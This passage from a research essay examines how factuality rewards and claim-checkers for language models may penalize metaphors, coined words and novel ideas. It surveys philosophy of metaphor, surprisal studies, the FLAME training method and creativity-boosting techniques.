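Metaphors can be original without using new words, but they pose another problem for factuality training because most are literally false. A critic once called the adult Tolstoy "a great moralizing infant", which readers would not take as a claim about his age. Whether a reward penalizes such a sentence depends on which claim the claim-checker extracts from it, and philosophers disagree about what metaphors assert.

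### What a metaphor asserts

Davidson (1978), in *What Metaphors Mean*, argued that a metaphor means only what its words literally mean. On this view, the metaphor "Tolstoy was an infant" is false. The simile "Tolstoy was like an infant" is true, but only trivially, because everything is like everything else in some way. The metaphor is valuable because readers see that it is too obviously false to be meant as information, so they look for likenesses between Tolstoy and an infant. These likenesses are not part of the sentence's meaning.

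Davidson compares metaphor with lying. Someone who believes in witches could say "She's a witch" about a neighbor as a metaphor or as a lie. The sentence and its meaning are the same in both cases, and only the use differs, so a checker that sees the sentence alone can't tell them apart. (Fiction raises a related problem, since a storyteller only pretends to assert things.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Metaphor* explains Paul Grice's rival account. When someone says "You're the cream in my coffee", the listener knows the speaker can't mean it literally, so they look for something the speaker could sensibly mean, perhaps that the listener is a luxury that has become a necessity. On this account, the speaker is committed to the truth of that unspoken statement.

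One objection to Grice is that a good metaphor has no single paraphrase. The philosopher Stanley Cavell took "Juliet is the sun" to mean that Juliet is the warmth of Romeo's world, that Romeo's day begins with her, "and so on".

Neither account treats the literal falsity of a metaphor as a factual error. Davidson's view suggests that a checker should skip the sentence, while Grice's suggests that it should check a paraphrase. But a checker that skipped every metaphor would miss sentences like "This vitamin is a shield against cancer," which could mislead people even though nobody thinks a vitamin is a shield. Davidson's view is compatible with checking the thoughts a metaphor inspires, because it allows that they can be true or false.

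### What claim-checkers do with figurative sentences

Consider the sentence "Betacyanin, the red pigment in beets, is the plant's superhero cape". A checker could treat it in four ways:

| Treatment | Claims sent for verification | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the sentence | None | None |
| Keep the checkable part | Betacyanin is the red pigment in beets | Supported |
| Extract everything as stated | The same claim, and that betacyanin is the plant's superhero cape | One supported, one unsupported |
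| Paraphrase | The same claim, and that betacyanin protects the plant | Depends on the search results |

Existing tools use different treatments. SAFE tends to extract everything, and it sent a similar simile for verification. Song and colleagues had three annotators compare SAFE's claims with those from their own extractor, which skips unverifiable content. The annotators preferred SAFE's claims in only 26 of 360 judgments. However, the comparison left out SAFE's last step, a relevance check that might have removed some of the figurative claims.

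Song and colleagues' extractor can still miss a metaphor that runs through a passage. Its input is generally limited to the sentence it is processing, at most three sentences before it, and one after. If a writer compares a company to a ship and says five sentences later that the company is taking on water, the input may not include the comparison that makes the later sentence figurative.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* presents a method that extracts only the checkable claims from a text. From a sentence stating that a partnership between two companies illustrates the power of innovation, it keeps only the claim that the partnership exists and counts the rest as interpretation. An unusual framing, such as describing a traffic jam as a pricing mistake, is also an interpretation, so the method should drop it and check the facts about traffic. The framing then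 wouldn't directly lower a factuality score. But a reward for the number of supported claims would favor replacing the framing with another fact, because the framing adds nothing to the count.

The claim-counting baseline of Chen, Asai and colleagues is more likely to count a metaphor as a factual claim. Its prompt instructs the extractor to list statements about the properties, functions and relationships of things, and to copy claims exactly as stated even if they appear false. A metaphor of the form "X is Y" fits that description. But the prompt also limits extraction to claims that someone could look up, so an extractor that applies this limit strictly might leave the metaphor out.

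Some tests deliberately count invented figures of speech as errors. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) tests whether models can generate, detect and translate Persian idioms and proverbs, and it classifies any expression that doesn't exist as a hallucination, not as creativity. This makes sense when a user asks for a real proverb, since they might repeat a fake one as if it were part of Persian culture. But training a model on this score could discourage new figures of speech even when nobody has asked for an established saying.

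### How often models misjudge metaphors

No published study appears to measure how often a full claim-checker rejects apt metaphors. The closest evidence comes from textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which resembles the verification step. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) tested seven models on five datasets of sentence pairs containing metaphors, then repeated the test with literal paraphrases in place of the metaphorical sentences.

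These error rates are for step-by-step reasoning. The paper's averages for four of the models leave out one dataset for metaphors and a different one for paraphrases, so the first two columns here average all five datasets.

| Model | Metaphors | Literal paraphrases | Metaphors in FLUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.1% | 20.3% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.5% | 20.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 13.7% | 14.9% |
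| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.6% | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.3% | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 19.8% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6% | 14.7% | 14.9% |

All seven models made slightly fewer errors with metaphors than with literal paraphrases. This doesn't show that metaphors are easier to understand, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and some may have changed the meaning enough to make the original label wrong. Most of the datasets also pair a metaphor with a sentence that shares most of its words. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that shared words and sentence length affect accuracy more than metaphor does.

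FLUTE is the dataset most relevant to claim-checking because its metaphors are the statements to be judged, whereas in three of the other datasets they are the evidence. Its error rates of 12.5% to 21% come from only 248 pairs and include metaphors wrongly accepted as well as those wrongly rejected. A real checker has a harder job because it must first find the evidence, and a search for superhero capes may not turn up a page on how pigments protect plants.

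Even a judge with a fairly low error rate could discourage metaphor under an all-or-nothing reward. If the judge wrongly rejects one apt metaphor in eight, an otherwise perfect answer with three metaphors would lose the reward about 33% of the time, while the same answer without metaphors would always receive it.

Original metaphors may be at greater risk than familiar ones. *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2021) gives an example in which RoBERTa-large correctly interpreted a sentence where fame "kindled" someone's ego but failed on one where a night sky "flurried" with a bombardment. RoBERTa-large is far weaker than current models, and the recent results don't separate new metaphors from familiar ones.

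### Whether low perplexity penalizes new metaphors

Even without a claim-checker, a preference for low-perplexity text could suppress new metaphors if they are harder to predict than familiar ones. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether they are harder to predict, using 16 versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The study compared the surprisal of each metaphorical word with judgments of the metaphor's novelty.

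Their main dataset has 15,155 metaphorical words from the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, which covers fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. Each word has a novelty score from −1 to +1, based on crowd workers repeatedly picking the most and least novel of four metaphors. Words that score 0.5 or more count as novel. In "The arrested water shone and danced", *danced* counts as novel with a score of 0.516, but *arrested* does not, with 0.417, even though the researchers use it as their example of a novel metaphor.

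The table shows how often a randomly chosen novel metaphor had higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one. Chance is 50%.

| Dataset | Novel metaphors | GPT-2 (smallest) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus, crowd ratings | 353 of 15,155 | 81.9% | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| Corpus, sense missing from dictionaries | 409 of 15,155 | 79.1% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| Sentences by linguists | 104 of 208 | 63.8% | 74.2% | 75.2% |
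| Sentences by GPT-4o | 100 of 200 | 75.6% | 77.8% | 76.8% |

The correlation between surprisal and the crowd's scores was 0.42 for the smallest GPT-2 and about 0.31 for the largest Llama and Qwen models. Giving GPT-2 the whole sentence, with a blank in place of the word, raised its correlation to 0.50.

A filter on surprisal would therefore remove a larger share of novel metaphors than of conventional ones, but most of the metaphors it removed would be conventional. Based on the GPT-2 figure, if surprisal follows bell curves of equal width in both groups, a cutoff that removes 10% of the conventional metaphors in the corpus (roughly 1,480) would also remove about half of the novel ones (roughly 180).

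Much of the link between surprisal and metaphor novelty comes from word rarity. In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (May 2026) compared surprisal with word frequency on the same 15,155 words. They used eight sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and followed the smallest through 154 stages of training. Word rarity had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the novelty ratings, higher than surprisal from any of the models. Surprisal's correlation with novelty peaked at 0.62 very early in training, when its correlation with word rarity in the training data was 0.95, and had settled at 0.45 by the end.

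For the fully trained small model, the correlation between surprisal and metaphor novelty is 0.45. Holding word frequency constant reduces it to about 0.12, as roughly estimated from the reported correlations. In ordinary text, a preference for low perplexity would therefore mainly discourage metaphors that use rare words.

However, word frequency can't fully explain why models find novel metaphors more surprising. The linguists' sentences use each word twice, once in a conventional metaphor and once in a novel one, so its frequency is the same in both. The largest Qwen model still gave the novel uses higher surprisal in about three-quarters of comparisons. Raters' typicality bias could therefore lower their ratings of a new metaphor even when all its words are common.

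Neither study varied factuality training. Momen and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, but only on how well surprisal tracked novelty. Instruction tuning weakened that link in most cases, but we can't infer from this whether it made new metaphors less likely.

### What counting rare phrases misses

Counting rare phrases before and after factuality training could be a misleading test for suppression, because rare phrases may not be creative. Saakyan and colleagues collected ratings from professional writers, and only about 9% of the ratings for the rarest quarter of expressions were "creative". In that quarter, 79% of the distinct expressions got no creative rating.

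Suppose training cuts the number of rare phrases in a set of stories from 1,000 to 700. If 9% of the original phrases were creative, the 300 that disappeared could include all of the 90 or so creative ones, or none. The count would also miss creative phrases made of common word sequences, and 8% of the distinct creative expressions fell in the least rare quarter.

The relationship between rarity and fit also differs between human and machine writing. In the human passages, which came from fiction in *The New Yorker*, rare expressions fit their context as well as common ones did. In passages by OLMo-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, each standard deviation of extra rarity was associated with about 38% lower odds that an expression fit. GPT-5's phrase "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" scored as very rare, but a rater found it out of place. Training that removed phrases like this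 would reduce the count of rare expressions and so look like suppression, though many readers would consider it an improvement.

Language models can do only part of the judging. Saakyan and colleagues asked models to find the expressions that the writers had marked. Given a few examples, GPT-5 scored about 41 out of 100 at finding novel expressions, compared with 10 for random guessing. It scored only 13.5 at finding expressions that didn't fit. A study of factuality training would therefore need human readers to judge whether unusual phrases work.

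The same study found that the odds of being rated creative were about half as high for expressions by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human expressions. It didn't vary factuality training, and it included only five passages from each of these models.

### Metaphors by people and by models

The ideas behind a set of metaphors can be alike even when the wording varies. In July 2026, Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, reported an experiment on metaphors with 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each writer described four experiences, such as sitting through a boring class, by completing "It feels like ___. This is because ___." (Strictly speaking, these are similes, so Davidson would call them true.)

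One group of writers worked alone, a second received five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing, and a third wrote their own metaphors and got help only with the explanations. The researchers converted each metaphor into a numerical representation of its meaning and measured its similarity to the average of the others on the same topic. Lower similarity means a more diverse set of ideas.

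| Writers | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI help with explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Receiving ideas from GPT-4o made writers' metaphors more alike, while receiving help with the explanations had no clear effect on the metaphors. Both kinds of help increased similarity when each metaphor was measured together with its explanation. Writers can therefore keep their own ideas while their wording becomes more uniform.

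Dong and Yakura also had three models answer as each writer, given details such as age, education and first language. Every simulated set was less diverse than every human one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had an average similarity of 0.528 when some answers were composed in other languages and then translated. More random sampling increased diversity up to a point. Only GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2 went further, and about one in seven of its words was then gibberish.

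A separate group of 351 people rated the human writers' metaphors from 0 to 100, without knowing whether AI had helped. AI ideas raised the novelty and surprise scores of writers who were native speakers by about 4.8 points. The gain was 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and 4.5 near the top. Non-native speakers had no clear gain on average. Individual metaphors can seem more novel while the set becomes less diverse.

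The experiment didn't vary factuality training, and nobody rated the simulated metaphors, so it doesn't show whether people or models write better ones. Its tasks would suit a test of factuality training well because the responses are feelings and comparisons, which contain few facts to correct. If a factuality-trained copy of a model produced a narrower set of metaphors than an otherwise identical copy, it's very unlikely that the cause would be a lack of facts to state.

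### Conceptual diversity after preference training

Unusual framings are harder to measure than metaphors because the novelty may be in which facts a writer selects. Researchers could give the same list of verified facts to two copies of a model, one with factuality training and one without, and ask each to explain a subject using only those facts. Readers could then identify the main question or category behind each explanation and judge whether it was unusual and useful.

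The closest evidence concerns how much concepts vary among simulated people. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. One model in each pair had been aligned, which here means trained on preferences from people or other models. They simulated different people by changing the prompt or the sampling temperature.

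In one task, each simulated person twice chose a color for words such as *chalk* and *obligation*. The diversity score measures how much more the choices differ between people than between one person's two attempts, so it should be higher when people have their own associations. Real people scored 15.82, and no model came close. Alignment lowered the score by an estimated 0.495, about 3% of the human value if the two figures are in the same units.

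The other task used questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model estimated the probability that a population held more than one version of a concept. Among real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for US politicians. In language models, alignment lowered it by 0.079 on average, a larger effect relative to the human values.

Murthy and colleagues did not vary factuality training, and their evidence about alignment is also limited. They left the base Llama model out of both analyses because too many of its answers were invalid. This left no baseline for the only model trained on human preferences, so the remaining pairs test only training on AI preferences. In the two pairs that include a Zephyr model, the models also came from different fine-tuning projects, so they may differ in more than alignment.

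The models also failed to show the greater diversity found in people's concepts of politicians. Murthy and colleagues speculate that alignment targets political subjects in particular. But most of the models without alignment also lacked this pattern, so alignment is probably not the whole cause.

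## Separating invented content from false claims

A claim-checker that rejects a good metaphor misclassifies invention as error. Several proposals try to distinguish the two more accurately by considering a sentence's purpose, what the prompt asked for, or how the content relates to existing knowledge. Others reward novelty separately, without making this distinction.

Some people see less need to separate invented content from false claims. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once described hallucinations as a good thing because he saw creativity as GPT's strength. In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, the creativity researcher Oliver Bown objects that people are creative without getting their facts wrong. He argues that creative work combines generating ideas with evaluating them. Brainstorming only postpones the evaluation. A language model is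 a powerful generator of ideas, but the user still has to evaluate them.

In one of Bown's examples, GPT-4 had to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". It answered "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" The part after the colon is wrong, though a different paper has that title. The error has no value as a creative idea, because the user wanted a title that exists. Bown also mentions a supermarket's recipe app that suggested a drink whose ingredients would produce chlorine gas. The recipe may have been new, but it lacked value, which the standard definition of creativity also requires.

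Bown also dislikes the word *hallucination* because it implies that the model checks its facts the rest of the time. GPT-4 on its own predicted plausible text, whether or not it was true. This point applies less to current assistants, which often search for sources. But it suggests why invented content is hard to separate from false claims. If the same process produces both, the difference must depend on something else, such as what the user asked for or what a reader will believe.

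### Real and pretended assertions

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), the philosopher John Searle argued that novelists pretend to make assertions. Someone who asserts something is committed to its truth, should have evidence for it and should believe it. A novelist writes the same kinds of sentences without these commitments, and isn't lying, because readers know the convention. Searle also held that nothing in the wording makes a text fiction. If that's right, a checker that sees only the text can't always tell whether these commitments apply.

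AI companies have to make a similar distinction when they write rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which asks them to be honest, separates sincere assertions from performative ones. An assertion is sincere when the speaker presents it as true, and performative when both sides understand that the speaker is doing something else, such as writing a villain's speech or arguing an assigned side of a debate.

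OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) introduced a new version organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The new version also explains how a model should use context to work out what people intend, and drops most of the detailed style guidance.

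*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, covers an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec. In that version, "Do not lie" was a user-level rule that users could set aside, and "Be creative" was only a guideline. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

An exception for requested fiction may not be enough. A reader argues in a comment on Mowshowitz's blog that a default rule against untrue statements will still make a model less creative, and less willing to speculate or draw conclusions, whenever the user hasn't explicitly asked for invention. Most of the coinages and metaphors discussed so far were not explicitly requested. For example, someone who asks for an explanation of office email might like a new word without having asked for one.

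Honesty rules also don't cover every hallucination. A lie requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, so a rule against lying doesn't rule out a fabricated title that a model produces with high confidence. A rule about uncertainty helps if the model has some sign that it is guessing, but otherwise only a check against sources will catch the error.

The published rules are also evidence only of how the companies want their models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

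### Sorting prompts

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, put the line between prompts. A request for a brief history of coffee needs accurate facts, while a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon needs imagination. They trained Llama-2 70B in three steps:

1. Sort. A fine-tuned version of the model labels each instruction as fact-based or not.
2. Imitate. For instructions that are not fact-based, SFT uses answers written by people. For fact-based ones, it uses answers that the base model wrote itself.
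3. Compare. For every instruction, DPO uses a pair of answers ranked by how well they follow it. Fact-based instructions can also contribute a factuality pair, made up of the answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct facts. The researchers discarded this pair if one answer followed the instruction much better than the other.

The case for training a model on its own answers to make it more accurate comes from a pilot study on Llama-2 7B. The model's biographies scored 55.4 for factuality when it could consult retrieved documents and 39.1 when it couldn't. Yet SFT on the more factual biographies produced a less accurate model than SFT on the less factual ones (35.7 against 37.9). DPO that preferred the more factual biographies lowered the score to 23.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that training a model on facts it doesn't know encourages it to write things it doesn't know.

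FLAME replaces human explanations with text the base model could already write. This could reduce novelty, because the human explanations may contain fresh comparisons or new terms. The paper doesn't measure this effect.

FLAME raised the factuality score for biographies to 47.9, from 42.3 with ordinary SFT and DPO. Wrong facts fell from 35.0 to 28.5 per biography while correct ones rose from 24.6 to 25.9, so the improvement didn't come only from making fewer claims. FLAME also matched the ordinary model on general instructions, which Amatya and colleagues failed to reproduce.

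To find out whether the sorting mattered, Lin and colleagues varied it in the DPO step. All of these versions started from ordinary SFT.

| Factuality pairs | Win rate on general instructions | Factuality of biographies | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 50.0% | 42.3 | 35.0 |
| From all instructions | 46.8% | 46.8 | 25.3 |
| From fact-based instructions | 51.7% | 45.0 | 30.3 |
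| From fact-based instructions, checking only factual sentences | 51.3% | 42.9 | 36.8 |

Using factuality pairs for every instruction gave the most accurate biographies and the lowest win rate. The drop in win rate could be due to chance, because with 805 test instructions a win rate can easily be off by about 3.5 points. Training on factuality pairs without any instruction-following pairs reduced the win rate more clearly, to 40.8%.

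The last row is discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect single metaphors. Its factuality reward skipped sentences that needed no check, such as the "Of course" at the start of an answer about the Commodore 64 computer. Skipping them removed most of the gain in accuracy, though it should have made the reward more precise. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the sorter, which was probably too inaccurate. If it wrongly exempts a factual sentence, the reward doesn't penalize the errors in that sentence.

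Repeating FLAME's comparison with a newer, better sorter, such as VeriScore's extractor, would show whether sorting sentences is a bad idea or whether a Llama 2 model did it poorly.

A better prompt sorter wouldn't fully protect creative writing, since training on factual tasks alone can still harm it, as Yu and colleagues found. FLAME's DPO step partly protects against this by also training the model on instructions that aren't fact-based. About 70% of the instructions in FLAME's general test were of this kind, so much worse responses to them would probably have lowered the win rate. But the test doesn't measure novelty, so a model's stories could become more alike without lowering its win rate.

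### New ideas that nobody can check yet

A request for a new scientific idea fits neither of FLAME's categories, because the answer should be both new and about the real world. In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study such outputs, which current evidence can't confirm or refute. They had models invent scientific concepts in three technical domains and collected 32,400 outputs and 1,080 human judgments.

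The researchers describe the outputs by their novelty and verifiability, and distinguish two regions. Region A, creative synthesis, contains new concepts with some basis in existing knowledge, while Region B, groundless fabrication, contains new concepts with no such basis. Region A made up 4.7% of the outputs, and it persisted when the researchers changed the model, the domain, the way of generating concepts or the way of representing their meaning.

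In another experiment, models produced ideas close to real scientific concepts that first appeared after their training data ended. This result is the better argument against treating every unsupported idea as an error, because a checker limited to the older sources would have rejected ideas that scientists later proposed. The experiment used controlled tasks in which models combined ideas, so it doesn't show how often a model would produce such ideas unprompted.

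Rewarding only creative syntheses is difficult when they make up 4.7% of outputs. Suppose a sorter correctly accepts 90% of the syntheses and wrongly accepts 10% of everything else. Out of 1,000 outputs, it would accept about 42 of the 47 syntheses, along with 95 other outputs. More than two-thirds of the rewards would go to the wrong outputs, and reinforcement learning would then make those more common. The same sorter could still be useful as a filter, because a person looking for ideas would have 137 outputs to read instead of 1,000 and would miss only about five of the syntheses.

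Yan and colleagues see their results as a basis for controlling hallucination more selectively, but they don't train a model this way.

### Rewarding novelty separately

If a factuality reward can't distinguish invention from error, a developer could keep it and add a second reward for novelty. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds four scores for the preferred answer to the DPO loss: diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. Each score has its own weight, so a developer can decide how much originality should count. *Diverse Preference Optimization* works on the training pairs instead. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes it as a filter that preserves good but rare answers.

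Neither description includes a separate score for accuracy. A fabricated citation can be novel and surprising, and it loses credit only if the measure of quality detects it. Yu and colleagues' model hallucinated more when they rewarded it only for good writing.

The weight changes in *CreativityNeuro* need no further training, and a developer can undo them, so they could serve as a separate creative mode. In a study with 720 raters, they raised originality by an average of 0.36 standard deviations on the Alternative Uses Task and by 0.40 on a task of designing game-show challenges. They also made word choice more varied when models listed unrelated words, with the models' ten most frequent words making up 25.5% of the words before the change and about 15% after it.

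However, usefulness fell. One model suggested making a book into a marimba by hollowing out its pages and gluing in strips of wood. Raters found this idea far more original than average, but less useful. The drop in MMLU accuracy described earlier doesn't show whether the creative mode would invent more facts in an essay, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) argue that directly rewarding creative answers is self-defeating, because it makes those answers more likely and therefore less new. They instead leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to write a primer, a short piece of advice for each prompt. In one example, the user asks what a time traveler notices first in a new era. The primer's advice is to focus on a single object that shouldn't exist there, and the answer describes an obsidian tablet with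 strands of glowing metal in its cracks.

A primer gets a high reward if the answers it leads to are good, different from each other, and different from what the answering model wrote before training. The researchers multiply the scores for these three qualities with several scores for the primer itself, so a low score on any one makes the reward small.

They tested the method on 100 open-ended prompts, with 64 answers to each, and counted the distinct answers that were both good and unlike the original model's.

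| Method (Qwen3-8B) | Good, new and distinct answers per prompt | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No creativity training | – | 90.5 |
| DGRPO, rewards answers directly | 7.6 | 77.3 |
| DARLING, rewards answers directly | 16.4 | 88.4 |
| Creative priming | 22.8 | 85.7 |

The primers also worked on larger models that weren't used in the training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number of distinct answers rose from 2.8 to 28.5 out of 64, and quality rose from 90.2 to 94.3. Like the variety that Verbalized Sampling recovers, these were evidently answers the model could already produce.

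The quality scores don't include a fact check. The judge rated instruction-following, coherence, completeness, conciseness, clarity and surprise, plus one to three criteria written for each prompt. Because surprise is one of the criteria, the scores partly reward novelty. "New" here means new to the answering model, so a cliché that Qwen seldom uses would count.

Still, priming has an advantage over methods that change the answering model. A developer can use primers only for creative requests, which leaves the accuracy of factual answers unchanged. Priming could also help test the suppression hypothesis. Researchers could give the same primers to two copies of a model, one with factuality training and one without. If the trained copy writes fewer novel and appropriate expressions by default but as many as the other copy when both are primed, the training made the model less likely to write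 such expressions without removing its ability to do so.

### One answer under each scheme

Suppose a magazine asks for a lively piece on the Baldwin effect, the idea that what animals learn can steer what their descendants inherit. A model's answer has six well-supported facts and these four sentences:

- Coined term: "Call it *scoutlearning*, when habits explore a path that genes later follow."
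- Metaphor: "Learning is the pencil sketch that evolution goes over in ink."
- Hypothesis: "City birds that now learn to ignore traffic may one day have chicks that hatch ignoring it."
- Fabricated citation: the paper by Downing, with the subtitle that GPT-4 gave it.

| Scheme | Coined term | Metaphor | Hypothesis | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech act | Exempt, as a proposal | Exempt, or check what it implies | Check that it reads as a guess | Penalize |
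| Prompt, if labeled fact-based | Risk of a penalty | Risk of a penalty | Risk of a penalty | Penalize |
| Prompt, if labeled not fact-based | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Novelty and verifiability | No claim to place | No claim to place | Decide between synthesis and fabrication | Outside both regions, since a search can settle it |
| Novelty reward alone | May gain | May gain | May gain | May gain |

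Only the speech-act scheme gives the right result for all four sentences, but it assumes a judge that can recognize the purpose of each one. Sorting by prompt treats all four the same way, however the prompt is labeled. The novelty and verifiability scheme is the most useful for the hypothesis, which the other schemes either accept without checking or treat like any unsupported claim.

The choice of scheme also affects which revisions raise a model's reward. Suppose the reward is the share of claims with support. If the checker counts all four sentences as unsupported claims, the score is 6/10, or 0.60. Removing the citation raises it only to 6/9, or 0.67, and the model must also remove the other three sentences to reach 1. If the checker counts only the citation, the score starts at 6/7, or 0.86, and removing the citation raises it to 1, so the model has no incentive to change the other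 sentences. Adding credit for coverage, as Wang and colleagues do in their combined reward, would make little difference, because a checklist of required points is unlikely to include a pencil sketch.

### Hard cases

Realistic fiction mixes pretended assertions with real constraints. Searle pointed out that if Sherlock Holmes took a geographically impossible route from Baker Street to Paddington Station, Conan Doyle would have made a mistake, even though Holmes never existed. The reader who commented on Mowshowitz's blog gives a similar example from historical fiction. A novelist might want to hear that a soldier can't reload a musket lying down, but not that the Duke of Wellington was at the other end of the field at the time. Another novelist might want only the correction about Wellington.

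Exempting stories from fact-checking would miss the musket, but checking every claim in them would wrongly flag Wellington. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem in their benchmark by stating in each prompt what the model may invent and using a support gate to enforce those limits. Ordinary users seldom specify what may be invented. A model could infer some of this from the genre, or list its inventions in a note after the story so that the writer can decide whether to keep them.

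An invented detail can also become a false claim if someone repeats it outside the story. In the time-traveler test, the model trained with DARLING wrote about people restoring a landslide area, with figures such as "40% survival, flood damage 3x next year". These figures are acceptable inventions within the story, but the same words would be false claims in a report on real landslides.

A coined term can mislead readers even when no sentence is false. If an answer introduces a term with "Call it *scoutlearning*", readers can tell that the word is new. But three paragraphs later, "Scoutlearning is common among songbirds" sounds like established biology, and someone who sees only that paragraph may go looking for the research. A checker with a short context window could miss the definition too. A simple remedy is to note once in the answer that the model coined the term, which also fits the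 Model Spec's idea of being truthful about what a model does. The checker can also look for a definition in the answer before searching the web. Researchers could measure the harm by asking readers afterwards whether biologists use the word.

If enough people start using the coined term *scoutlearning*, it becomes an ordinary word, and a checker that once rejected it will find plenty of support for it. The fabricated citation stays false however often people repeat it, because Downing's paper doesn't have that subtitle.

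Schemes that give each prompt a single label work worst on prompts that mix genres. FLAME's examples of instructions that aren't fact-based include a question about whether the internet's focus on engagement causes most of its problems. An answer would be partly opinion but could easily contain made-up statistics, and FLAME would create no factuality pair to discourage them. The examples also include a question about what went into the model's own creation, even though that question has true and false answers.

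Labeling passages within an answer would suit such prompts better. Albalak and colleagues mention a related method, CreativeInstruct, which teaches a model when to enter passages biased toward creativity. A magazine piece could then have an inventive opening and a sober account of the evidence. But even a rule that citations always belong to the sober part would have exceptions. Jorge Luis Borges wrote stories full of references to books that don't exist, and a user who asks for a story like his wants fake citations.
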